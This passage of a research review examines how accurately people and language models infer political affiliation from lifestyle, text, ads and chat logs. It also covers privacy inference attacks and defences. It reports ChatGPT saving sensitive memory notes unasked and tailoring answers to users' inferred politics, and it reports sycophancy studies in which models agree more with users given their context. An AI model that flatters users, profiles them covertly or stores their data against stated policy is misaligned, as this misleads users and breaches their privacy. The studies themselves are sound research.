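To find out whether lifestyle stereotypes are true, researchers have to measure both what people believe about a group and how its members behave. *Measuring the accuracy of lifestyle-based judgments on political affiliation* (Ouellet and Tremblay-Antoine, 2024) did this in Quebec. Participants chose the lifestyle and demographic attributes they thought fitted supporters of three parties. The researchers compared these choices with the 2022 provincial election votes reported by users of Datagotchi, an app that Ouellet helped to create.

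Participants associated pickup trucks, hunting and motorised outdoor sports with the right-wing Conservative Party of Quebec, and lattes with its opponents. Stereotypes matched actual voters especially closely for the left-wing party Québec Solidaire, since visiting museums and galleries was the best predictor of voting for it. Supporters of the more centrist Liberal Party were hard to stereotype, and motorised sports were the only lifestyle attribute strongly associated with voting Liberal. Conservative voters also had much the same lifestyle as people who don't vote, so someone who seems Conservative because they drive a pickup truck may not vote at all.

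The comparison shows that people often know which way a habit leans politically. This is a narrower finding than the one Ouellet's university announced, that people are generally very good at guessing others' politics from lifestyle. Americans who associate lattes with liberals have the direction right, for example, but guessing politics from lattes still gives a balanced accuracy of only 53.5%.

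Talaifar, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Lifestyle polarization on a college campus*, tested beliefs about habits that are less widely seen as political. Up to 1,229 undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin rated themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. They also let an app track them for two weeks through their phone's location, microphone, movement sensors and logs of calls, texts and unlocks, and answered short questionnaires up to four times a day about where they were, what they were doing and with whom. The researchers used these data to measure 61 behaviours across social life, movement, work and leisure.

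Liberals and conservatives differed in small but reliable ways, most of all in leisure. Talaifar reports in *Left vs. Right* that conservatives spent more time at bars, parties and other noisy places, while liberals spent more time at home and on social media. Dolan (2025) reports in *Liberals and conservatives live differently* that the average gap was about as large as the one between men and women in the sample.

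Personality and religion accounted for some of the gaps, as Talaifar, Jordan and colleagues report in *Supplemental Materials for Lifestyle Polarization on a College Campus*. Conservatives walked and studied more, but these differences were no longer statistically reliable after the researchers adjusted for conscientiousness. The same was true of conservatives' extra visits to religious places after the researchers adjusted for religiosity. These adjustments help explain the habits, but someone who sees a student walk into a church can still use the visit as a clue to the student's politics without knowing how religious the student is.

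In a second study, 156 other undergraduates at the same university judged whether liberal or conservative students did more of each of the 61 things, or whether there was no difference. They were right about roughly a quarter of the behaviours, while picking at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time. Most of their errors were predicting a difference where the phone data showed none. More than a third of the behaviours must therefore have shown no reliable difference, so a student who answered "no difference" every time would have beaten the average.

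The scoring may somewhat understate the students' accuracy. They answered on a sliding scale, which the researchers reduced to three categories, so the number of errors depends on how far the slider had to move to count as a difference. Some of the "imagined" differences may also be real but too small for the first study to detect. A second measure avoids these problems by testing whether students perceived larger gaps where the real gaps were larger. They did so for leisure, but not overall.

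The real differences were greatest in leisure, which is also easier to observe than study habits or phone calls. That may explain why the Quebec results look so much better. Ouellet and Tremblay-Antoine asked about trucks, hunting and museums, which people see and joke about. Talaifar and colleagues mostly asked about routines that have no common stereotype, and students who had to answer anyway seem to have made one up.

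Individual students got between 8% and 72% of the behaviours right. Conservative students were somewhat better at telling larger gaps from smaller ones (a correlation of 0.23 between conservatism and accuracy), but they did no better on the number of behaviours they got right, so it isn't clear that either side understands the other's habits better.

### Exaggerated pictures of the parties

The best-known evidence that Americans misjudge the parties is about demographic groups, and researchers can check those beliefs against large surveys. For *The Parties in our Heads* (2017), Ahler and Sood asked 1,000 Americans in March 2015 to estimate what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to four groups with a reputation for supporting that party.

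| Group | Party | Average estimate | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Democratic | 41.9% | 23.9% |
| Union members | Democratic | 39.3% | 10.5% |
| Gay, lesbian or bisexual | Democratic | 31.7% | 6.3% |
| Atheist or agnostic | Democratic | 28.7% | 8.7% |
| Evangelical | Republican | 41.6% | 34.3% |
| Southern | Republican | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| Aged 65 or over | Republican | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| Earning over $250,000 | Republican | 38.2% | 2.2% |

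Respondents overestimated the groups by 342% on average. That average is raised sharply by the estimate for rich Republicans, which was 17 times the true figure. The average error for the other seven groups is still about 157%.

Ahler and Sood explain the errors with the likelihood ratio. A trait comes to represent a group when it is much more common there than elsewhere, even if it is rare in both. When people then picture a typical Republican, they think of the distinctive trait and forget how few people have it. Bias was greater for the opposing party. Democrats overstated the size of the Republican groups by 515% on average, while Republicans overstated it by 381%. For every group except the rich, bias was also greater among people who followed politics closely, evidently because they had seen more of the stereotype.

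### Why researchers disagree about accuracy

Other researchers find that people's beliefs about groups are reasonably accurate. Jussim (2018) calls the accuracy of stereotypes one of the largest and most replicable effects in social psychology, but acknowledges that some stereotypes are wrong. Scaduto cites studies by Orr and Huber and by Carlson and Hill as evidence that the links people perceive between politics and other traits may be fairly close to the real ones.

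Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers score accuracy. Across the eight groups in Ahler and Sood's table, the average estimates correlate with the true shares at about 0.64. People roughly know which groups are larger, so a researcher who scores beliefs by correlation would call them fairly accurate, while one who measures distance from the truth would call the same answers badly wrong.

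The format of the question also matters. The average estimates all lie between 29% and 42%, while the true shares run from 2% to 36%. People with no idea of the answer tend to write a middling number, which is almost always far too high for a group that makes up 2% of a party. Carlson and Hill's *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs* was designed to separate this kind of uncertainty from real error. Subjects guessed how actual respondents to a national election survey had voted in 2016, giving each guess as a probability. They received small payments for accuracy and learned about each respondent step by step.

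Uncertainty can't fully explain Ahler and Sood's result. They tested experimentally whether poor numeracy or ignorance of the groups' size in the population was responsible, and concluded that the misperceptions were real and specific to the parties. People who follow politics closely also made larger errors, when they should have made smaller ones if uncertainty were the only cause.

The studies also differ in the direction of the question. Ahler and Sood asked what share of Republicans are rich. Carlson and Hill's subjects were given a person's traits and guessed the vote, as a reader looking into a fridge does. Someone can fail at the first task and succeed at the second. Suppose, with invented numbers for Republicans, that 6% of Democrats and 3% of Republicans are gay, and someone believes the figures are 32% and 16%. Both estimates are far too high, but the ratio between the parties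 is still 2 to 1. If the parties are equally large, this person will correctly guess that a gay stranger has a two-thirds chance of being a Democrat. Direction doesn't explain every difference between the studies, though, because Orr and Huber, like Ahler and Sood, asked about the traits of a party's supporters.

All of these studies used demographic traits, so they don't show how accurately people guess politics from food or hobbies. The fridge quiz, the Quebec comparison and the campus study are more direct evidence. Together they suggest that people often know the direction of a well-known lifestyle stereotype, overestimate its strength, and guess poorly from ordinary routines.

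Exaggerated stereotypes distort people's confidence in their guesses more than the guesses themselves. In a group with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, a latte drinker has a 64% chance of being liberal. Someone who believes that half of all liberals prefer lattes, but knows the true 9% for conservatives, would put the chance at 85%. This person would guess "liberal" and be right as often as someone who knew both true rates, but would be far too confident. A language model that had absorbed the exaggerated version from human writing would be overconfident in the same way. Where conservatives outnumber liberals three to one, the exaggeration also changes the guess. The true chance is then 37%, but someone who believed the stereotype would put it at 65% and guess "liberal" when "conservative" is more likely.

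## Tests of language models on non-political text

The classifiers based on Likes, browsing and tweets were all trained on data from people whose politics the researchers already knew. A language model can estimate a stranger's politics from their posts without this training.

### How a model learns about writers without labels

In training, a language model practises predicting the next word of a text. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 blog post about GPT-3.5, makes the point that predicting well requires some idea of who is writing. With only two kinds of writer, the best prediction for a word is

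P(word) = P(liberal) × P(word if liberal) + P(conservative) × P(word if conservative)

where P(liberal) is the chance that the writer is liberal, given the text so far. Suppose liberals would continue a certain sentence with the word "problematic" 4% of the time and conservatives 1%. If the earlier text gives no clue to the writer's politics, the best prediction is 2.5%. If it makes the writer 80% likely to be liberal, the best prediction is 3.4%. A model that picks up the clue predicts better, so training rewards it for doing so, although nobody has labelled the writer.

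A language model learns how people write about a page and its fans, including the exaggerations. This is a less direct record of the facts than labelled Likes, from which a program can learn how many of the fans are liberal.

### Debate.org and Reddit

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of political inference, using two collections of English-language posts. The first came from Debate.org, where 1,776 users had identified themselves as Republicans and 1,735 as Democrats. Together they wrote 22,265 arguments. Whoever started a debate filed it under one of 23 categories, and the researchers classed all debates outside "Politics" as general.

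The Reddit collection covered 1,992 users, 993 from the conservative forum and 999 from the Democratic one. Lee and colleagues gathered up to 100 recent comments from each user and removed those posted in the two partisan forums. They then combined each user's remaining comments in the same forum into one "text". GPT-4o used the forums' descriptions to sort them into the same 23 categories.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, then judged each text separately, answering "Republican" or "Democratic" and rating their confidence from 1 to 5. Random guessing gives an F1 of 0.5. Across all topics, GPT-4o's F1 on single texts was 0.647 for Debate.org and 0.624 for Reddit, while Llama's was 0.619 and 0.534.

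Those averages include openly political texts. On general texts alone, GPT-4o scored 0.619 and 0.606. The best conventional programs, trained on 80% of the labelled texts, scored 0.612 and 0.579. The difference on Debate.org is too small to be statistically reliable, so GPT-4o's advantage in classifying a single text was mainly that it needed no labelled examples.

GPT-4o did much better when the researchers combined all of a person's texts, which they tried in three ways. Suppose GPT-4o labels three of a user's texts "Republican" with a confidence of 2 and two texts "Democratic" with a confidence of 5.

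- A simple majority gives "Republican", by three to two.
- Weighting each guess by its confidence gives "Democratic", by ten to six.
- Counting only the texts with the highest confidence also gives "Democratic", by two to none.

Counting only the most confident guesses usually worked best, and the whole-user scores in the table use this method.

| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
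| One general text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| All of a user's general texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| The same, after a filter removed texts that looked political | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| All of a user's political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

With two equal groups and errors spread evenly between them, an F1 of 0.80 means that about 80% of the guesses were right.

The gain came from a few texts, which GPT-4o's confidence ratings were good enough to identify. Most texts gave GPT-4o almost no information about the writer's party. Its guesses were no better than chance where its confidence was lowest, and scored above 0.8 where it was highest. The best method used 2.4 of 21 general texts for the average Reddit user, and 1.6 of 5.4 on Debate.org.

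Lee and colleagues' comparison of whole users somewhat exaggerates the lead over conventional programs. They combined the conventional programs' guesses by simple majority, because these programs supposedly don't produce confidence scores. Several of them do. Logistic regression, for example, gives a probability with every guess. When GPT-4o also had to use a simple majority on the general Reddit texts, it scored 0.642, against 0.619 for the best conventional program. With its confidence ratings it reached about 0.69. (All three figures come from a test on a fifth of the data at a time, which is why they are lower than the 0.799 in the table.)

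### Which topics give a party away

Politics and religion were the most revealing topics on Debate.org, but science (F1 of 0.698) and health (0.687) came fairly close. Economics and society were also informative, more so than lifestyle topics such as sports and music.

The order of topics was similar for both models, with a correlation of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit. For GPT-4o, the order was also similar across the two sites (0.67). The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model or one group of users.

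Lee and colleagues suspected that a topic is more revealing when it is closer to politics, and they measured closeness in two ways. One compared the wording of a topic's texts with that of political texts, using a program that turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. The other counted how many people took part in discussions of both. On Debate.org, GPT-4o's score for a topic had a correlation of 0.57 with similarity of wording and 0.63 with shared participants. Similarity of wording alone therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in scores between topics, and shared participants alone for about two-fifths.

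The researchers also averaged GPT-4o's confidence for each word, using all the texts containing it within a category. The words with the lowest averages included "foods" in health debates, "penny" in economics, "space" in science and "car" in Reddit's car forums. Those with the highest included "abortion", "tax" and "climate", as well as popular culture terms such as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift".

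### Opinion cues and lifestyle cues

Much of this result must come from the opinions writers expressed. Democrats and Republicans on Debate.org used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so the words alone don't show a writer's side. GPT-4o could only have benefited from such texts by using what the writer said about these issues. Someone who argues about abortion in a debate filed under health is still expressing a political opinion.

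Some of the Reddit forums labelled "general" are also political, as Lee and colleagues' lists of examples show. "Science" includes a forum for climate sceptics, "Philosophy" one for anarcho-capitalists, "Funny" one for memes about the conservative psychologist Jordan Peterson, and "Society" one called MarchAgainstNazis. Lee and colleagues suggest that entertainment topics were more revealing on Reddit than on Debate.org because the Reddit data are newer and lifestyle has become more political. Another likely reason is that "Entertainment" on Reddit includes a forum that mocks baby boomers and one about the podcaster Joe Rogan.

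To check for hidden political content, Lee and colleagues trained a program on half of the users to tell political texts from general ones, then used it to remove political-looking texts from the other half's general writing. On Debate.org, GPT-4o's user-level score was 0.685 for all users before filtering and 0.670 for the other half after it. On Reddit, the scores were 0.799 and 0.722. GPT-4o's margin over the chance level of 0.5 was about 8% smaller after filtering on Debate.org and about a quarter smaller on Reddit.

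The researchers take this as evidence that their findings are robust, and GPT-4o clearly did better than chance after the filtering. But the Reddit filter was poor at recognising political texts, with an F1 of 0.673, so it must have missed many of them. More than a quarter of the Reddit result probably depends on political content. Some of the remaining signal will come from opinions on subjects such as vaccines or student debt, which a filter trained on political forums wouldn't flag.

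The clearest candidates for lifestyle cues are words that one side used much more. Democrats on Reddit were more likely to mention Taylor Swift and, in the car forums, "EV" and "Rivian" (a maker of electric trucks). But these tastes were not politically neutral. Electric vehicles and Swift had both become subjects of political argument by the time Lee and colleagues collected the comments in 2024, and someone who mentions Tesla may be talking more about Elon Musk than about cars.

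The study gives no score for food. GPT-4o classified the cooking and baking forums under "Arts", together with forums for books, tattoos and woodworking. No category isolates people's tastes, because the models read everything a person wrote in a forum, and a comment in a cooking forum can be about who is to blame for the price of eggs. The evidence fits the comparison of Facebook Likes, where food and drink pages were among the least divided and political pages were the most divided.

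### Age, income and home town

Most research on what language models can infer about writers leaves out politics. It follows *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether nine models could work out eight facts about Reddit users: age, sex, education, occupation, income, location, place of birth and relationship status. *Beyond PII* (2025), a survey of what people think a chatbot can work out from a message, uses the same eight.

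Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. To illustrate the method without exposing anyone, they made up a comment by someone who always gets stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left lane to keep clear of trams. On the real profiles, its first guess about a personal fact was right 85.5% of the time, ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. One of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time.

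Reddit profiles don't list these facts, so the researchers read the comments and wrote down whatever they could work out. Unlike the models, they could see the names of the forums and use a search engine. They kept 1,066 labels that they were fairly certain of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible (520 people times eight facts). The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about facts those readers could find, not how often a model can discover a given fact about a random user. Agreement at this level still matters for privacy, because the researchers estimate that a model does the work at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast.

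*Language Models Model Us* tested GPT-3.5 on essays of about 300 words from 2012 OkCupid dating profiles. The model guessed traits that the writers had stated elsewhere in their profiles, so the labels didn't depend on a reader's judgement.

| Trait | Baseline that ignores the essay | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| Education (college or not) | 56% | 79% |
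| Age (over 30 or not) | 53% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

GPT-3.5 did far worse on sexual orientation than a baseline that used only the base rates. If 93% of the writers were straight, as the baseline suggests, GPT-3.5 must have labelled at least 26 of every 93 straight writers gay or bisexual. It treated faint hints as strong evidence of a rare trait. Guesses about support for a small party or fringe movement could easily go wrong in the same way.

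The two studies differ on whether a better model helps. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, matched 51% of Staab and colleagues' labels. The version with 70 billion matched 66%, and GPT-4 did better still. On the dating profiles, however, there was no clear difference between GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4. The labels may explain the disagreement. A human reader had found every fact in the Reddit test in the comments, so a better model can find more of them. The dating profiles included facts that may be impossible to infer from the essay, however good the model is.

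*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) suggests that size helps models infer personal attributes mainly within the same model family. Larger versions of Llama-2 and of Qwen3, a Chinese open model, were usually more accurate than smaller ones. But Google's Gemma-4 with 12 billion parameters did better than Qwen3 with 14 billion, and Llama-2 with 13 billion did worse than several smaller models.

Chat logs may reveal more than forum comments because people confide in assistants. In the most extreme case reported in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), 15 of 21 personal attributes, including clinical ones, were correctly inferred from one conversation. This indicates what can happen in a long and personal exchange rather than what is typical.

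### Profiles from pictures and advertisements

Models that accept images can apply the same method to photographs. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, cite recent work in which models extracted personal attributes from pictures people uploaded and combined clues from whole photo albums. Their own study used the advertisements Facebook showed people, which those people had not chosen.

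The data came from 891 Australian volunteers who had installed a browser plug-in that recorded more than 435,000 ads. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash processed them in three steps:

1. It turned the picture and text of each ad into a short description, with a list of categories and any brands, products or places.
2. It read the descriptions from one browsing session in order, guessed the user's attributes and wrote a summary of its reasons.
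3. It read all of a user's summaries and made a final guess.

The guessed attributes included age, gender, income, education, employment and party preference. According to Chen and colleagues, the guesses were consistently better than estimates based on census data and at least as good as those of human judges, at less than a hundredth of the cost. A single browsing session was often enough to produce a useful profile.

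Of these tests, the one using Facebook ads comes closest to measuring consumption, since most ads are for things to buy. But ads are different evidence from purchases, because Facebook chooses which ads to show partly by predicting who will respond to them. The ads a person sees therefore already reflect Facebook's predictions about that person, and Gemini may have been recovering those predictions. Any ads from parties or campaign groups would also make party preference easier to guess than it would be from purchases alone.

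### Does anonymising the text help?

A common way to protect people is to strip names, places and other identifying details from text before sharing it. Staab and colleagues tested this with a commercial Microsoft tool set to delete locations, people, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%, although the tool had deleted every place name it detected.

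The researchers had also rated how hard each fact was for a human to find, from 1 for facts the writer more or less stated to 5 for facts that took careful inference. Deleting details worked best on the easy facts.

| Difficulty for a human reader | GPT-4 on the original text | GPT-4 on the anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
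| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Level 4 is an exception because those facts often depended on looking up a particular name, such as that of a local event, and the tool removes names. The tool had almost no effect on level 5 facts because they depended on dialect, context and combinations of details that no list of forbidden items covers.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) repeated the exercise on real conversations with ChatGPT. In February 2026, 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete histories. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, removed every message in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then guessed the users' traits from the remaining messages. Zaman and Garimella report a weighted F1, the average of each group's F1 weighted by group size.

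| Trait | Always naming the largest group | Program trained on the same data | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Language explains part of the country result, because many Brazilians write in Portuguese. In one passage the paper describes deleting place names, but in another it describes only counting them, so some may have remained in the text.

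Llama's mistakes followed stereotypes. Its explanations tended to associate technical questions with men, technical skill with living in the West, fluent English with being American, and an interest in modern things with youth. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men and correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. When it placed users outside the four countries, it chose the United States or Britain 91% of the time. Shared ideas about what each side keeps in its kitchen also misled readers of the fridge quiz about some households. A model's written explanations may not show how it reached its answers, but Llama's errors fit the same stereotypes.

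A smaller test covered the politics of 212 of the Indian users, who also donated their Google and YouTube histories. Llama had to infer whether each person had voted for the ruling party, the main opposition or another party in the 2024 election. Its weighted F1 was 0.52 from ChatGPT conversations, 0.46 from Google searches, 0.43 from YouTube searches and 0.29 from videos watched.

Zaman and Garimella don't report what a simple rule would score on this question, so the 0.52 is hard to interpret. If a share *s* of the users voted for the most popular option, always naming that option gives a weighted F1 of 2*s*² / (1 + *s*). In the full group of 1,057, 66% were men, and the formula gives 0.52 for always answering "male", which matches the table. If about two-thirds of the 212 voted for the same party, Llama's guesses about their votes were no better than naming that party every time. The filter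 looked only for statements about age, gender, family, religion and ethnicity, so it left political messages in place. The result is therefore a weak test of lifestyle cues, because Llama was guessing from ordinary chat logs that included politics.

When Lee and colleagues deleted texts that looked political, GPT-4o's score on Reddit fell but stayed well above chance. Deleting place names to anonymise text had a similar effect on location inference. A user who keeps politics out of most conversations may still express enough opinions in a few of them for a model to infer their politics.

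Newer defences try to prevent the inference itself instead of deleting a fixed list of details. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), for example, adapts Staab and colleagues' method of attack to test what a model can still infer. Tastes are harder to protect this way than place names, because a complaint about traffic still makes sense without the word "Melbourne", but a request for a recipe can't be answered if the food is removed.

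### Rebuilding an election from profiles

Language models have also learned how demographic groups vote. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 2021 Czech parliamentary election in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*. They described each of 3,880 people from a representative survey in a few Czech sentences covering gender, age, education, region, district, size of town, employment, household income, satisfaction with living standards and interest in politics. Four OpenAI models then estimated how likely each person was to have voted and to have chosen each party.

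The researchers added up the probabilities without forcing a single guess for each person:

vote share of a party = sum of P(voted) × P(party if voted) over all people, divided by the same sum over all parties

Someone with an 80% chance of voting and a 30% chance of choosing a party adds 0.24 of a vote to that party's total. Neruda and colleagues report that the totals came close to the official result and that parties from the same political bloc tended to rise and fall together.

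Accurate totals can hide poor guesses about individuals, and Neruda and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A model that gave every respondent the national vote shares would reproduce the election result exactly while revealing nothing about any of them. One of the four models, GPT-4.1-nano, gave 61% of respondents a zero probability of having voted, though about two-thirds of the electorate turned out. The models were trained on text written after the election, which may have included the result. To gauge this, the researchers also asked the models for the result without giving them any profile.

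Neruda and colleagues cite earlier work by Bisbee and colleagues, who had a language model answer survey questions in the role of real respondents. The average answers could match the population's, but nearly half of the statistical relationships between traits and answers differed significantly from those in the human data, and some ran in the opposite direction. A system that guesses one user's politics depends on those relationships, which is another reason for caution about its guesses.

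### No test of food or shopping alone

No published experiment seems to have given a language model only a person's food or shopping choices and checked its guess about their politics. The studies here test related questions. Lee and colleagues used real political labels, but their texts mixed tastes with opinions. Chen and colleagues used material about products, but Facebook had selected it. The Czech profiles did not include tastes.

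The political tests also used models that are no longer close to the best. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025, and none of these studies measures how well the strongest models of late 2026 guess politics. Newer models would probably do better on long and varied text, which contains more cues. When a model has only one cue, its accuracy is limited by how closely that cue is related to politics. For the latte, the limit is a balanced accuracy of 53.5%.

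Researchers could easily run the missing experiment. They would give a model the survey answers about products that Bertrand and Kamenica used, without any training examples, and compare its accuracy with the low 70s that their trained programs reached. The model would probably score lower. Much of the signal in a shopping survey comes from differences of a few points between political groups on products that nobody writes about in political terms, such as baking chips and canned beans. A program can learn those differences from thousands of labelled shoppers, but a language model can learn them only if someone has written about them.

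When a model can't infer a writer's politics from a text, it could at least report low confidence. GPT-4o reported low confidence on texts containing "foods", which is encouraging. The evidence is limited, though, because those texts came from Debate.org users who were arguing about health rather than describing what they ate.

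## What assistants and advertisers do with inferred politics

Language models guess people's politics moderately well when researchers ask them to. Users of a chat assistant rarely ask for such a guess, but the assistant may make one anyway and adjust its answers. The company that runs it may also use the conversations to choose advertisements. Both uses depend partly on what the system stores between conversations.

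### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about a user and uses them in later conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. The users had requested their ChatGPT histories under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and donated them for research.

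The researchers checked whether the message that led to each note contained a word such as "remember" or "save". Only 4% did, so they concluded that ChatGPT had saved the other 96% of notes unasked. The true share of unasked notes may be somewhat lower, because the trigger words they list are English and most of the users lived in Europe.

OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT won't save sensitive information unless they ask. But Dash and colleagues classed 7% of the notes ChatGPT had saved as *special-category data*, the GDPR's term for specially protected facts such as political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. More than half of the users (54%) had at least one such note. GPT-4o classified the notes, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average, so the figure for such a rare class is rough.

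Few of these notes can have been about politics. Health appeared in 61% of them, which leaves only about 56 of all 2,050 notes to cover politics, religion, ethnic origin and everything else on the list. The researchers also found that 84% of all notes followed directly from what the user had written. ChatGPT's memory is therefore mostly a record of what people said, but that includes tastes and opinions from which a model can later draw conclusions.

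### Answers that match a user's politics

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether such a record changes ChatGPT's answers. They invented a Republican voter and a Democratic voter, each with opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, but neither persona named a party or a country. They gave ChatGPT the opinions either through custom instructions, a settings box where users describe themselves, or through conversation, which continued until ChatGPT saved the opinions to memory. A third, neutral user gave no opinions. All three then asked the same eight questions in new chats, such as how to improve America and what the world's biggest problems are.

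Repeating the statements up to ten times did not make ChatGPT save them, so the researchers argued for each opinion at length. ChatGPT saved the Democratic persona's support for abortion rights after eight messages, then its views on diversity programmes and guns after one message each. For the Republican persona, the researchers sent 20 messages against diversity programmes and 10 expressing concern about vaccines, but ChatGPT offered only counterarguments and saved neither view. They finally ordered it to remember both, so the Republican persona's memories came partly from explicit instructions.

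ChatGPT apparently treated the four opinions as a sign of a whole party's outlook. With custom instructions, it advised the Republican persona to improve America by finishing physical barriers on the border, though the persona had never mentioned immigration. Asked how to improve the world, it suggested church programmes and secure borders. It suggested automatic voter registration and clean energy to the Democratic persona. But its replies about climate change were much alike for everyone, and the choice of news stories was unrelated to the persona.

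The researchers measured the shift with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two answers of 100 distinct words each that share 40 have a similarity of 40/160, or 0.25.

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Republican and Democratic, both by memory | 0.24 |
| Republican and Democratic, both by custom instructions | 0.24 |
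| Republican by memory and Republican by custom instructions | 0.23 |
| Democratic by memory and Democratic by custom instructions | 0.30 |
| Neutral and Republican (memory, custom instructions) | 0.25, 0.26 |
| Neutral and Democratic (memory, custom instructions) | 0.31, 0.32 |

These figures don't show that politics affected the answers. The answers to two versions of the same Republican persona had no more words in common than the answers to a Republican and a Democrat. ChatGPT's answers also vary between attempts, and the researchers don't report how similar two answers to the same user would be. When they repeated the news question on another day, most of the stories changed even for the same persona. The content of the answers is better evidence, especially the border barriers, which are hard to attribute to chance.

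ChatGPT's answers to the neutral user were closer to its answers to the Democrat, which Karadal and Keküllüoğlu take as a sign that it leans left by default. If so, its answers would have to change more to match a Republican user's politics than a Democrat's.

The invented personas also limit the result. Each one held the party-line view on all four subjects, while many real voters mix views from different parties. Their opinions were openly political, so the experiment shows what ChatGPT does with strong evidence of a user's politics, but not that a weaker clue, such as a latte recipe, would have the same effect.

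### Guesses from real conversations

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 students at American universities spent two weeks using a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini for anything they would normally ask an assistant. They sent an average of 90 queries each, on topics including coursework, budgets, restaurants, travel and anime.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 read each student's conversations and describe the student's views on American politics, inferring as much as possible. The students rated the descriptions from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", or said the model hadn't inferred any views. GPT-4.1 Mini's description was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude's for 45%. The other 55% of Claude's results include cases where it declined to guess and descriptions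 that students rated inaccurate. Both models declined to guess far more often about politics than about personality. The researchers suggest that ordinary queries reveal more about personality.

The students' own politics make the scores hard to interpret. Of the 38, 17 called themselves liberal or very liberal and 10 moderate. A model that ignored the conversations and described everyone as mildly liberal could have satisfied those 27 students, the same 71%. The match may be a coincidence, but Jain and colleagues don't report how such a model would score. The test was also scored differently from most others, because the students judged a written description instead of having a guess checked against their party or ideology.

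The researchers also measured *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or repeat their views back to them. Each student read pairs of short explanations of a possible US policy on subjects such as taxes and immigration. The model wrote one explanation in each pair after seeing the student's conversations and the other without seeing them. Students rated how close each explanation was to their own views, from 1 to 4.

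On average, access to the conversations did not reliably change how close students found the explanations to their own views (+0.18 for Claude and −0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini). But each step up in the accuracy rating of the model's description of a student's politics went with an extra 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A student whose description was "very accurate" therefore found the explanations closer to their own views than a student whose politics the model hadn't inferred, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Nobody had asked the models to adapt these explanations. This is a correlation, though, and students who reveal their politics to a chatbot may differ from the rest in other ways.

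Agreement with users about their personal lives followed a different pattern. The researchers took ten disputes from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counted how often each model did not suggest that the poster was at all at fault.

| Model | No suggestion of fault, without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
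| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no reliable change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The memory profile was a model's summary of the student, based on the conversations, and the prompt containing it also included an instruction to personalise the answer. That instruction may explain much of the increase in agreement, but inferred politics doesn't seem to. Neither the students' political views nor the models' understanding of their personalities predicted how much agreement rose, and even unrelated conversations with no personal details raised it by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini.

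### Stereotypes applied to the wrong person

In both studies, the system had either something a person had written about their views or two weeks of their conversations. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, gave models little except tastes and habits. They wrote 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some items were neutral, such as bread and water, and others were stereotypically associated with an age group, gender, race or social class, such as miso soup with Asian people and beer with men. They ran the conversations on three small open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, and did not test politics.

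A model can make an assumption about a user without stating it. To look for such assumptions, the researchers used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained the probes on introductions in which users stated, or didn't state, facts such as their age or race, then applied them to later parts of the conversations.

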